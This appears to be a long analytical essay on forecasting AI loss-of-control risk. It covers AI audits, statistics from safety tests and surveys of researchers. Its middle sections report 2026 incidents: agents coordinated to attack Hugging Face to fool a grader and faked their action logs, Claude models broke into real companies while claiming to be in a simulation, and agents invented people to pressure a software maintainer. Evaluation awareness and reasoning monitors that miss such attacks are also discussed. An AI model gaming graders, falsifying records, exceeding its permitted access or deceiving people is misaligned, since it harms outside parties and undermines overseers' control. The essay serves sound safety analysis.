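*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal with dozens of contributors, shows how far outside examination of AI companies is from what other industries expect. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they considered the best of current practice, examiners rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, examiners see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. The top two levels aren't technically or organizationally feasible yet, and only at the fourth could examiners rule out serious deception by the company. METR's new arrangement at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than the first.

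Brundage and colleagues would also like a body to oversee AI auditors, as the United States has for the accountants who audit public companies. Without one, a company can shop around for a lenient auditor, and the public can't easily tell which auditors are lenient. The White House agreement that six companies signed in September commits them to using outside auditors, but it is voluntary, and Tom's Guide points out that companies still have considerable control over what those auditors see and publish.

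### Systems that nobody has built

Even if every company gave examiners everything they asked for, the examiners would learn only about systems that already exist. Hubinger's 10% figure is about the next ten years, and most of the systems that will matter in that time don't exist yet.

To see how serious this objection is, suppose an audit proved that there was no risk at all for three months. If the 10% is spread evenly over the decade, removing three months lowers it to about 9.8%. If most of the danger comes later, when systems are more capable, the audit removes even less. Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. In October 2025, METR reviewed an early risk report from Anthropic. Two of the claims it examined were that Claude Opus 4 could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks and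 that it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist across conversations. Neither claim is much evidence about a model that the company will build in 2030.

Besides checking whether today's systems are safe, examiners can measure how fast new ones are arriving, which matters for any forecast with a deadline. Someone who expected dangerous systems in 15 years at the old pace would have to expect them in seven and a half, within Hubinger's decade, if the whole field permanently doubled its speed. METR measured only one company, on tasks that are easy to grade, so the full adjustment isn't justified. Some adjustment is reasonable, and METR's measurement gives more reason for it than public information alone did.

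Examiners can also find out what today's safety depends on. METR's reassuring conclusion in the spring relied on two conditions: the agents were poor at stealth and strategy, and they had to reason in writing that people can read. Either could stop being true. If a company announces a model that can do long chains of reasoning without writing them down, outsiders will know that the second condition no longer holds, even if nobody has examined the new model. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to list its assumptions so that its conclusion lapses when one of them fails.

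A company's habits may outlast its models. Feynman learned a good deal about the Shuttle's future from how officials explained away the damage to its seals. Similarly, an examiner who sees how a company responds to a warning today learns something about how it will respond to a more serious one, even if it is running a different system by then.

None of this addresses whether people could control systems much more capable than these, which is the question that divides Hubinger from Kaplan. METR's experience is evidence that insiders' high numbers don't come from having seen something decisive. METR saw much of what Anthropic's researchers see, and it could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk even where Anthropic redacted the evidence. If it had found something close to proof that future systems will escape, it would probably have said so. Instead, it reports that much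 of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to read it. An outsider therefore has some reason to defer to insiders on how fast AI is improving, but much less on whether it will stay under control.

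## What tests and incidents say about future loss of control

Outsiders can also study how AI models behave, because developers and government institutes publish test results. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed tests in which AI agents attacked real organizations or people who had nothing to do with the test. Using these incidents to forecast loss of control requires several assumptions, even though the incidents may look like the start of the track record that forecasters lack.

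### From a test to a forecast

In a typical test, researchers give a model the same task many times and count how often it does something its developer wouldn't want. Suppose a model gets around its restrictions in two runs out of 100. Anyone who uses that result to predict what AI will do in five years is assuming that the test revealed everything the model can do, that the model behaves the same way outside tests, and that later models will resemble it.

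Tests can miss part of what a model can do, because testers have limited time or leave out tools or helpers that would improve its performance. Testers therefore try to remove obstacles. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), to find out what a capable attacker could achieve, the institute switches off the filters that block hacking requests and gives models internet access. This makes the test a better guide to ability but a worse guide to everyday behaviour.

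Behaviour is harder to test than ability because a model may misbehave only in situations that testers didn't think to set up. Anthropic (2026) admits that its audits before release did not reveal misalignment as severe as what it found this summer. It had never tried a hacking exercise that was impossible to solve within the rules and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested, which METR (2026), in a review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, calls evaluation awareness. The usual worry is that the model then behaves better than it otherwise would. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes four tests out of five, testers will measure a rate of only 1%. The summer's incidents suggest that tests can also overstate the rate of misbehavior.

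### The attack on Hugging Face

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran them without the safeguards on its public products or the monitoring of written reasoning that it used for much of its other work.

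Many of the exercises were impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, or 22%, and these made up 93% of the exercises that the agents discussed during the incident. Agents with no legitimate way to finish looked for other ways, and about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages that the others could read. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, where they took a limited amount of private data.

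Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR and Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automatic grader worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal the answers. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any exercise. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they got the flag, and would fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

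The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board joined in anyway, though some agents refused and a few tried to stop others. Agents also learned to fake entries in the records of their own actions. At least 7% of the records investigators examined contained fakes, and all those they found were small, obvious trials. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) writes that the agents, whose target was the grader, only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

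The rate of attack depends on which agents are counted. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the agents that OpenAI launched, but they were most of the agents that found the message board. They also didn't make 700 independent decisions. One agent wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In an estimate of how often such attacks happen, the July incident therefore counts as one event.

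The investigators had more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say they can't rule out that the model misled them, though they noticed no lies. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover three things a forecaster would most like to know: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour.

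OpenAI partly answers the last of these. In a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack, attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding computer systems became more common, and training rewarded some of them. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in July. If so, any developer that makes the same mistake could produce a similar model.

### Taking the internet for a simulation

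OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models broke into the systems of three real organizations in six of the 141,006 runs reviewed. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they were connected to the internet by mistake.

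In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with almost the same name as the fictional target and took data about its users. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it collected from one of them to get into a security company's database. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the company as real.

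Anthropic first judged, on 30 July, that this was closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, reasoning that the models had been told they were in a simulation and had believed it. It revised that judgement in September, after experiments in which it replayed the record of an incident up to some point, changed the evidence the model saw, and watched what the model did next.

Telling Opus 4.7 that it lacked permission changed its behavior much more than showing it that its target was a real company. When Anthropic replayed the moments around the attack unchanged, the model went on to interact with the real company's system 69% of the time. Adding proof that the company had existed for years left the rate at 67%. Adding a notice that access was not permitted cut it to 23%, and most of the remaining interactions were harmless reading. A direct instruction from the person running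 the exercise cut it to zero.

Mythos 5 was more worrying. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, but stronger evidence that the system was real did little to change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that were shown the same evidence without the history were much more likely to recognize that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. The company also said that it should not have relied on what a model wrote to make such strong claims about what the model believed.

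A model may behave worse when it treats a situation as a test, because nothing in a test is real, and it may reason its way into treating the situation as one. A bad result in an artificial test could therefore overstate the danger outside it. The usual worry about evaluation awareness is the opposite, that models behave better when they detect a test.

When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 situation in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after writing that their surroundings were simulated, which was true. The test therefore doesn't show whether they would have held back on the real internet or mistaken it for a simulation and acted the same way.

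The case also casts doubt on a safeguard that METR relied on in its spring assessment, companies' ability to read what their models write while reasoning. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads this reasoning and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's argument. Other safeguards, including the filters on a public Claude model, would have blocked the attack.

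The most encouraging event in the July report was mostly luck. Anthropic had noted that only its newest model stopped when it realized its target was real, and took this as a tentative sign that more advanced models respond better. When Anthropic later replayed that moment many times, the same model stopped in only about one run in 18.

### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's case is the easiest to analyze statistically because the institute published both the number of incidents and the number of runs. It gave seven models a hacking challenge against a simulated network, with internet access on and the developers' filters off. In 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents instead took a total of 19 actions against real people or organizations.

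In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it called the margin narrow in several cases because people had stopped the attacks by being alert.

Ten out of 122 is 8.2%. With so few events, the true rate under those conditions could easily be higher or lower. A true rate of 4% would produce ten or more incidents only about one time in 40, and a rate of 15% would produce ten or fewer about as rarely. The 95% interval is therefore roughly 4% to 15%.

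Even 122 clean runs would not have shown that the rate was zero, just as 200 reactor-years without a core melt did not show that for reactors. A rate of 2.5% would still have been barely plausible, since it would produce 122 clean runs in a row about 4.6% of the time (0.975¹²²). As a rule of thumb, n clean runs rule out rates above about 3/n. Showing that something happens less than once in a million runs therefore takes about three million clean runs, all under the conditions that matter.

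These calculations assume that the runs were independent, which they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. If this made the 122 runs equivalent to only 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to about 3% to 18%.

The incident rate also varied widely between models. Nine of the ten runs with incidents involved Mythos 5, a rate of 21% across the 43 runs it took part in. GPT-5.6 Sol had an incident in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had none in 44 runs combined, but that is only about nine runs each, and nine runs without an incident are compatible with a rate as high as 28%. An outsider can therefore conclude little about any one of these five models from its clean record.

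Even the 21% describes Mythos 5 only in AISI's test. In Anthropic's simulation of a similar situation, its rate was about 80%. Anthropic's July review, which covered several models, found incidents in one run out of 23,500, although most of those runs probably had no internet access to misuse. These figures differ so much because the conditions do. AISI chose a hard task, accidentally led the agent in some runs to believe that it had no permitted solution, and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. OpenAI found that changing the conditions, by using the instructions and software of its public product, could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

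Nobody has tested whether the same factor applies to AISI's 8.2%, but if it did, the rate would be about 0.08%. At that rate, a million such tasks would still produce about 800 incidents. But hardly any ordinary user asks an agent to break into a network, so even 0.08% is probably much too high for everyday work.

The figures also don't set a limit on what later models might do. AISI had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier generations, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. Newer models aren't consistently better or worse than older ones. In Anthropic's replays, Opus 5 always held back at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to its attack. At the matching point in the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back, while the older Opus 4.6 did so about 85% of the time. A forecaster could draw a rising or a falling trend from the same models,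 depending on which incident she picked.

A period without incidents can mislead in a similar way. In March 2026 METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 was very low, though not negligible. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Nobody knew then that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a third party's systems during a test in January, which Anthropic discovered only in August. METR's point about public use still stands, because the January case happened before release. But the seven-month delay shows that a lack of known incidents can be weak evidence of safety when nobody has searched the records.

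### Warning or accident

Some people close to these events see them as early signs of what researchers have long feared. OpenAI calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), agrees and adds that it "might be the last one we get".

The best evidence for this view is that some agents in the July attack stopped working on their own exercises and began collecting access and passwords that might help the whole group. Carlsmith's argument predicts this, since power helps with almost any plan. AISI also found deception that nobody had asked for, and some of its agents went out of bounds even when they had what they needed to do the task properly.

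Others attribute the incidents to mistakes in how companies set up their tests. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the test environments had been sealed off as intended. In its January case, the model tried eight times to give up on a task that had become impossible, but the stop command didn't work. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". In all three sets of incidents, the investigators traced the behaviour to agents trying to complete or pass their exercises, and found no sign of a separate goal. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", a term that suits either view and presumably refers to the spirit that grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted.

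A set-up mistake explains Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's. Anthropic had accidentally left a connection open, whereas OpenAI had closed its connection and tested the barrier, and the agents got through by combining flaws that nobody knew about. OpenAI's security team had responded to earlier trouble on 5 July by removing exposed passwords and rebuilding the affected system, but by 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board.

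The two views lead to different predictions. If the set-up caused the incidents, serious ones should become rare once companies seal their test environments, monitor them in real time and let agents stop when a task is impossible, and they should stay rare as models become more capable. If the incidents were early signs, better-equipped agents should keep finding ways around the new barriers, including in ordinary work, and should get better at hiding it. Some should eventually also seek access or resources for purposes that outlast the task.

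The next year could provide much stronger evidence than the last one did, as an invented example shows. Suppose a reader gives the early-signs view a 10% chance of being right. She thinks incidents like the summer's had a 90% chance of happening if the view is right, and still a 60% chance if it is wrong, because companies were running so many hacking tests with weak barriers. Multiplying her odds of 1 to 9 by 90/60 raises her probability to only about 14%. Now suppose the companies fix their set-ups, and she gives another serious incident within a year a 60% chance if the view is right and a 10% chance if it is wrong. Her probability should then rise to 50% if one happens and fall to about 7% if none does.

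But she would have to be sure that none had happened. The Medicare case took months to become public, and a year with none reported could also mean that companies had paused their riskiest work.

Even if the early-signs view is right about what AI agents are willing to do, loss of control also requires that they be able to evade human control. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, concluded that current systems show early signs of some relevant abilities, but not at levels that could enable loss of control. It called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous", according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). The report came out in February, before any of these incidents were public.

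METR thought in the spring that agents could not keep a large rogue operation going against a company determined to shut it down, and the July attack doesn't clearly contradict that judgement. The agents were running on OpenAI's own computers. Their assault on Hugging Face faded on 12 July, when a large share of their runs ended for reasons the investigators never learned, and OpenAI stopped the agents once it saw what was happening. But its alarm only went off on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, and by then the agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

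## Surveys of AI researchers

Incidents don't give a probability of catastrophe, so people who want one often ask the researchers who build AI. Probably the best-known attempt is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, the median answer to a question about extinction and other outcomes was 5%, with answers ranging from 0% to 100%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes newspaper headlines that presented this result as a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity.

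### How the survey works

For the 2023 survey, Grace's team looked for everyone who had published at six leading venues for AI research (five conferences and a journal) and found contact details for around 20,000 people. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that the team sent an advance notice, a personal invitation and then many reminders, and paid respondents about $50 each. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Of those contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded.

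The survey has more questions than most people would sit through, so each respondent sees a random selection. Everybody gets a question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)". Near the end, everybody also gets one of these:

- The general question, which went to about half of the respondents, asks for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction", or else a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
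- The loss-of-control question is the same except that the cause is "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".
- The 100-year question is the general question with a deadline, "within the next 100 years".

On the general question, 1,321 researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, adds that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. With so many respondents, chance differences in who got the question would move the mean by only about 1.2 percentage points in either direction, so asking more people of the same kind would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

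The loss-of-control question had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, even though it describes a special case of the same event, which can't be more likely than the event itself. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent. But they were assigned at random, so careful answers should have been no higher for the special case. Researchers tend to give round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median straight from 5% to 10%, but that doesn't explain why it moved up. Perhaps a question that supplies a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine, and people often mistake what is easy to imagine for what is likely.

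Almost all the questions in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) were identical to those used in 2016 and 2022, so the answers can be compared over time. The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5% in all three years.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (smartmania.cz) gives a median probability of 10% and a mean of 18% for human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, based on 1,489 answers. The lower and upper quartiles, which Hanania cited, were 1% and 25%. About a tenth of the people contacted responded.

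This is the current result. Although the median doubled within 14 months, the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18%, and one of the 2023 questions already had a median of 10%. Researchers' estimates of the risk may therefore have risen a little or hardly at all. The answers were also 21 months old when published, so they don't reflect what researchers learned from the models of 2025 and 2026 or from the attacks that AI agents carried out in the summer.

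### The 85% who did not answer

The usual complaint about these surveys is that worried researchers are more eager to take part. This could distort the results if unworried researchers never start the survey or quit partway through.

In the 2023 survey, 95% of those who answered any question reached the last page, and on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. Grace calculates that the median would still be 5% even if all the missing people had been the least worried.

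The people who never started the survey are a bigger problem. Grace's calculation implies that at least 55% of respondents answered 5% or more. If the share was exactly 55%, and researchers with such views responded at a rate of 16.5% while everyone else responded at 13.5%, the two groups would be equally common among all the researchers invited. That difference of three percentage points is small and easy to miss, and any wider gap would put the true median below 5%.

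Grace has several reasons to think there was no such gap. Most people could not have known the survey would ask about extinction, because the invitation was vague and the word first appeared on the third page of questions. Only about 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any. Professional AI safety researchers are probably keener to respond, but there are few of them. Just 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

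In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed report on the 2023 survey, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues also checked for bias in who took part. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People with an undergraduate degree from Asia also responded at a lower rate than average, and they gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so including more of them would have raised the result.

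Her best evidence comes from respondents who had thought about the social impact of such machines "a little" or "very little". Their median was also 5%, and they can hardly have filled in the survey out of long-standing fear. This largely answers the charge that activists produced the number. It doesn't exclude subtler selection, since someone who has never thought about AI catastrophe may still find the idea silly and close the page. In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined the survey a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them said, among other reasons, that they disliked what such surveys lead to.

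Some conclusions hold even if response bias is severe. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023 gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Even if the researchers behind the 38% figure were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, they would still make up about 17% of all the researchers invited. An outsider can therefore reject the claim, which Grace says people have often made, that hardly anyone in the field is worried. The exact median deserves much less trust, especially in the 2024 survey, which had a lower response rate.

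Other surveys don't offer an easy way out. AI Impacts points to a larger survey of AI researchers in which only 4% responded.

### Does thinking about it help?

If respondents who had hardly thought about the subject give the same median as everyone else, the 5% in Grace's survey seems to owe little to expertise. Respondents who had given the subject "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought gave similar or somewhat higher numbers. If the worry were just a confused first reaction, one would expect more thought to dispel it, and it doesn't seem to. But more thought doesn't lead researchers to agree either.

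AI Impacts surveys researchers who have published at leading conferences. Their publications show that they can improve AI systems, but show little about whether they can predict what people will do with much better ones, and nobody has tested them on that. Cooke's method would weight respondents by their answers to test questions, but AI Impacts weights them equally. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that a guess is no better founded because many people share it.

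Since policy is based on guesses anyway, Grace prefers the guesses of many fairly well-informed people to the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision. She doesn't claim that the forecasts are highly reliable.

### Does 5% mean 5%?

Few people practise distinguishing a probability of 1% from one of 0.001%. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is barely conceivable may write "5%" because it looks small on a scale from 0 to 100.

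An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that runs forecasting tournaments, makes this worry hard to dismiss. The institute gave members of the public examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to state the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts reports that their answers were lower by a factor of almost a million. Dividing 5% by a million gives one in 20 million.

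Grace doubts that this undermines her results. Someone whose real guess is one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and it's hard to see why he would answer 5%. Many researchers answered 10% or 50%, and the same confusion would have to explain their answers too. She also knows of no other experiment that has found the effect. If thinking about other rare events did bring people's estimates down to tiny numbers, she would expect researchers who have thought a lot about the subject to give lower estimates, but they don't.

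Her point about rounding is convincing. But the people in the experiment may have had no number in mind and taken their cue from the question, rather than starting with a tiny number that the percentage scale inflated. An answer of 5% looks cautious on a scale that runs to 100, and even one in 1,000 looks alarming next to the odds of a lightning strike. The experiment changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't separate their effects, and it gives no reason to believe the lower figure over the higher one. AI Impacts already assigns different wordings at random. If it gave half of the researchers it surveys the "1 in X" format next time, it would learn whether they are as easy to sway as the public.

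Researchers are certainly sensitive to wording on other subjects. When AI Impacts surveyed them in 2023, their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the automation of every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, interprets the later date as including the time the economy needs to adopt the machines. But the question was about when occupations could be automated, and occupations are made up of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify.

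By comparison, answers to the extinction questions look stable, with medians of 5% or 10% in every version. However, every version asks for a percentage, and changing the answer format made the enormous difference in the experiment.

Some polls use verbal ratings instead of probabilities. playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on an online poll of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in October 2026. Asked whether self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 30.4% found this very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible and 7.8% not plausible at all. Respondents who chose "very plausible" could have meant a 5% chance or a 50% chance.

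### One number from many people

Even if every researcher meant exactly the probability they gave, someone would still have to combine the answers. For example, five researchers might answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 70%.

- The median is the middle answer, 5%.
- The mean is the sum divided by five, 96.1% ÷ 5 = 19.2%.
- The geometric mean is the fifth root of the product, (0.001 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.7)^(1/5) = 3.7%.

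The mean depends mostly on the highest answers. If the most worried researcher raises their estimate from 70% to 95%, the mean rises to 24.2%, while the geometric mean rises only to 3.9% and the median doesn't change. This is why the mean in the real surveys is so far above the median.

The geometric mean is sensitive to very low answers. If the least worried researcher's answer goes from 0.1% to one in a million, the mean stays at 19.2% but the geometric mean drops to 0.9%. If she answers zero, the geometric mean is zero whatever the other four answer. Some researchers did answer 0% in 2023, so the geometric mean of the real answers is zero unless an analyst replaces the zeros with a small number, and then the result depends on which number the analyst picks.

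It has another defect. The five researchers' chances of *avoiding* catastrophe are 99.9%, 99%, 95%, 80% and 30%, and their geometric mean is 74.2%. Together with 3.7% that makes 77.9%, though one of the two things has to happen. An analyst can fix this by scaling both figures up until they add to 100%, which puts the risk at 4.8%. (This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.)

The right average depends on the purpose. The mean is the fair probability to bet at for someone who thinks one of the five is right but has no idea which. The median is better if a few respondents might be careless or joking. The geometric mean of the odds suits someone who thinks the difference between 0.1% and 1% matters about as much as the difference between 1% and 10%.

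The researchers still disagree. In the invented example, the median would be the same if all five had said 5%, so it doesn't show how far apart their answers are. One researcher thinks catastrophe is 700 times as likely as another does. At least one of them is badly wrong, and averaging their answers doesn't show which one. Clearer questions would remove some of the disagreement, but Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk.

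### Groups with higher numbers

In February 2026, 59 people who attended a meeting for leaders in AI safety and related fields estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Nobody said less than 5%. Respondents didn't all have the same event in mind. One put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought most of the risk was disempowerment, which they said might not be bad. Another didn't count it as disempowerment if humans as they are today were gone but human preferences still shaped the future.

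A month later, Kestin and Soares polled an audience at Harvard for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He summarized the book's argument for about 13 minutes, then discussed it with Kestin, a physicist who raised objections, and took audience questions. Of about 180 people present, 89 filled in the survey both before and after the event.

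| Group | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | 10% |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | As in October 2023, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% |
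| The same audience after the talk | As before the talk | 60–80% |

Self-selection could explain much of this pattern, since people seldom build a career, or even spend an evening, on a risk that they put at one in a million. If the organizers had drawn their guests from the more worried half of the AI researchers in the December 2024 survey, the median guest would have given the researchers' upper quartile, which is 25%. That is also the safety leaders' median. The questions weren't identical, so the exact match is partly luck. But the comparison shows that safety leaders could give much higher numbers without knowing anything that other researchers don't.

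However, ordinary researchers can't be assumed to be neutral. People who think advanced AI will probably kill everyone have a good reason not to work on it, and Kestin and Soares point out that this could make researchers' estimates too low. Narayanan and Kapoor, as described earlier, suspect the opposite bias. Selection explains why groups differ, but not which group's estimates are most accurate.

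The form of the question probably also affected the Harvard figures. Respondents had to assume that companies would go ahead largely unimpeded, which makes catastrophe more likely. They also chose from seven ranges instead of filling in a blank. Only one range was below 5%, and five were above 20%. The median answer before the talk, 40–60%, was the middle option, which people often choose when they are unsure.

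After the talk, 29 people chose a higher range and six a lower one. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject changed most, with 60% choosing a higher range and none a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two chose a lower range and none a higher one. The share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. The arguments may explain some of these changes, but people may also have felt some pressure to agree, even though their answers were anonymous, and one of the study's two authors was the main speaker. Readers who are new to the subject may find that their estimates depend a lot on whom they heard last.

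A larger study of experts produced figures that sound more alarming than the safety leaders' estimates, but they concern a milder event. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of risk from AI. Assuming companies and governments carry on as they are, the panel gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. It gave AI with dangerous capabilities, the risk it rated most severe, a 21.5% chance.

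"Catastrophic" here can mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a single severe hurricane can cause losses that large. These figures are therefore not comparable to estimates of p(doom).

The estimates are also hard to combine. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the risks overlapped completely, it could be as low as the panel's 21.5% estimate for dangerous capabilities. The risks do overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under several of them, so the panel's overall expectation could be almost anywhere between those two figures. Saeri and colleagues say the numbers summarize what experts believe and aren't calibrated frequencies.

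### Laboratory and academic researchers

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about what happens when AI systems can do AI research themselves. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth in what AI can do.

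There are at least two explanations. Company researchers use better systems earlier and may know something that academics don't. Alternatively, people who expect explosive growth may prefer to work where they think it will happen. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed gives some support to the first explanation, though a doubling is far short of explosive growth. Seventeen of the 25 also expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable systems for their own use. Anthropic's three unreleased models fit that prediction, although a company may just need time to prepare a model for release.

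The majority of 20 out of 25 is less striking than it would be in a random sample. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 accepted. Of the 25, they found seven by searching for papers with terms such as "intelligence explosion", eight through workshops on related subjects, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations from people they had already interviewed. These methods are unlikely to reach someone who considers the whole idea absurd, unless that person has written a critique of it.

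The same caution applies to video interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies, which the nonprofit Palisade Research released in 2026. smartmania.cz reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented. Such interviews can show which arguments insiders find persuasive, but not how many insiders agree with them.

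### Agreement among language models

AI systems agree most closely on this question. On 6 November 2026, Kauk, a psychologist at the University of Jena, put AI Impacts' general question to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and used the answers of 241 of them, from 33 developers. He asked each model five times and averaged its answers. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The researchers' answers in 2023 varied five times as much. The models chose loss of control as the most likely cause 88% of the time.

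If 241 people had worked on the question separately and come this close to each other, it would be impressive. Averaging works because different people make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. Mistakes that everyone shares don't cancel, and they don't show up in the spread of the answers either. Statisticians express this with a correlation ρ between the errors of any two respondents. If it's the same for every pair, n answers are worth only

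n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, 241 answers are worth about two. Even with ρ at 0.1 they are worth fewer than ten.

Nobody knows ρ for these models, but it's probably high. Developers train them on much of the same text, which may well include AI Impacts' question and its published results. The models referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Newer models agreed with each other more closely than older ones did. This may only mean that developers' training data and methods have become more alike, whereas closer agreement among people might be a sign of growing knowledge.

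Some of the results don't look like simple copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. When the models reasoned more, their best guesses barely changed, but the upper end of the range they gave as possible rose. Kauk considers whether capable models might be starting to draw on some knowledge of their own abilities, but he stresses that the data don't show this. Price is a rough measure of ability, and developers may have trained the expensive models differently.

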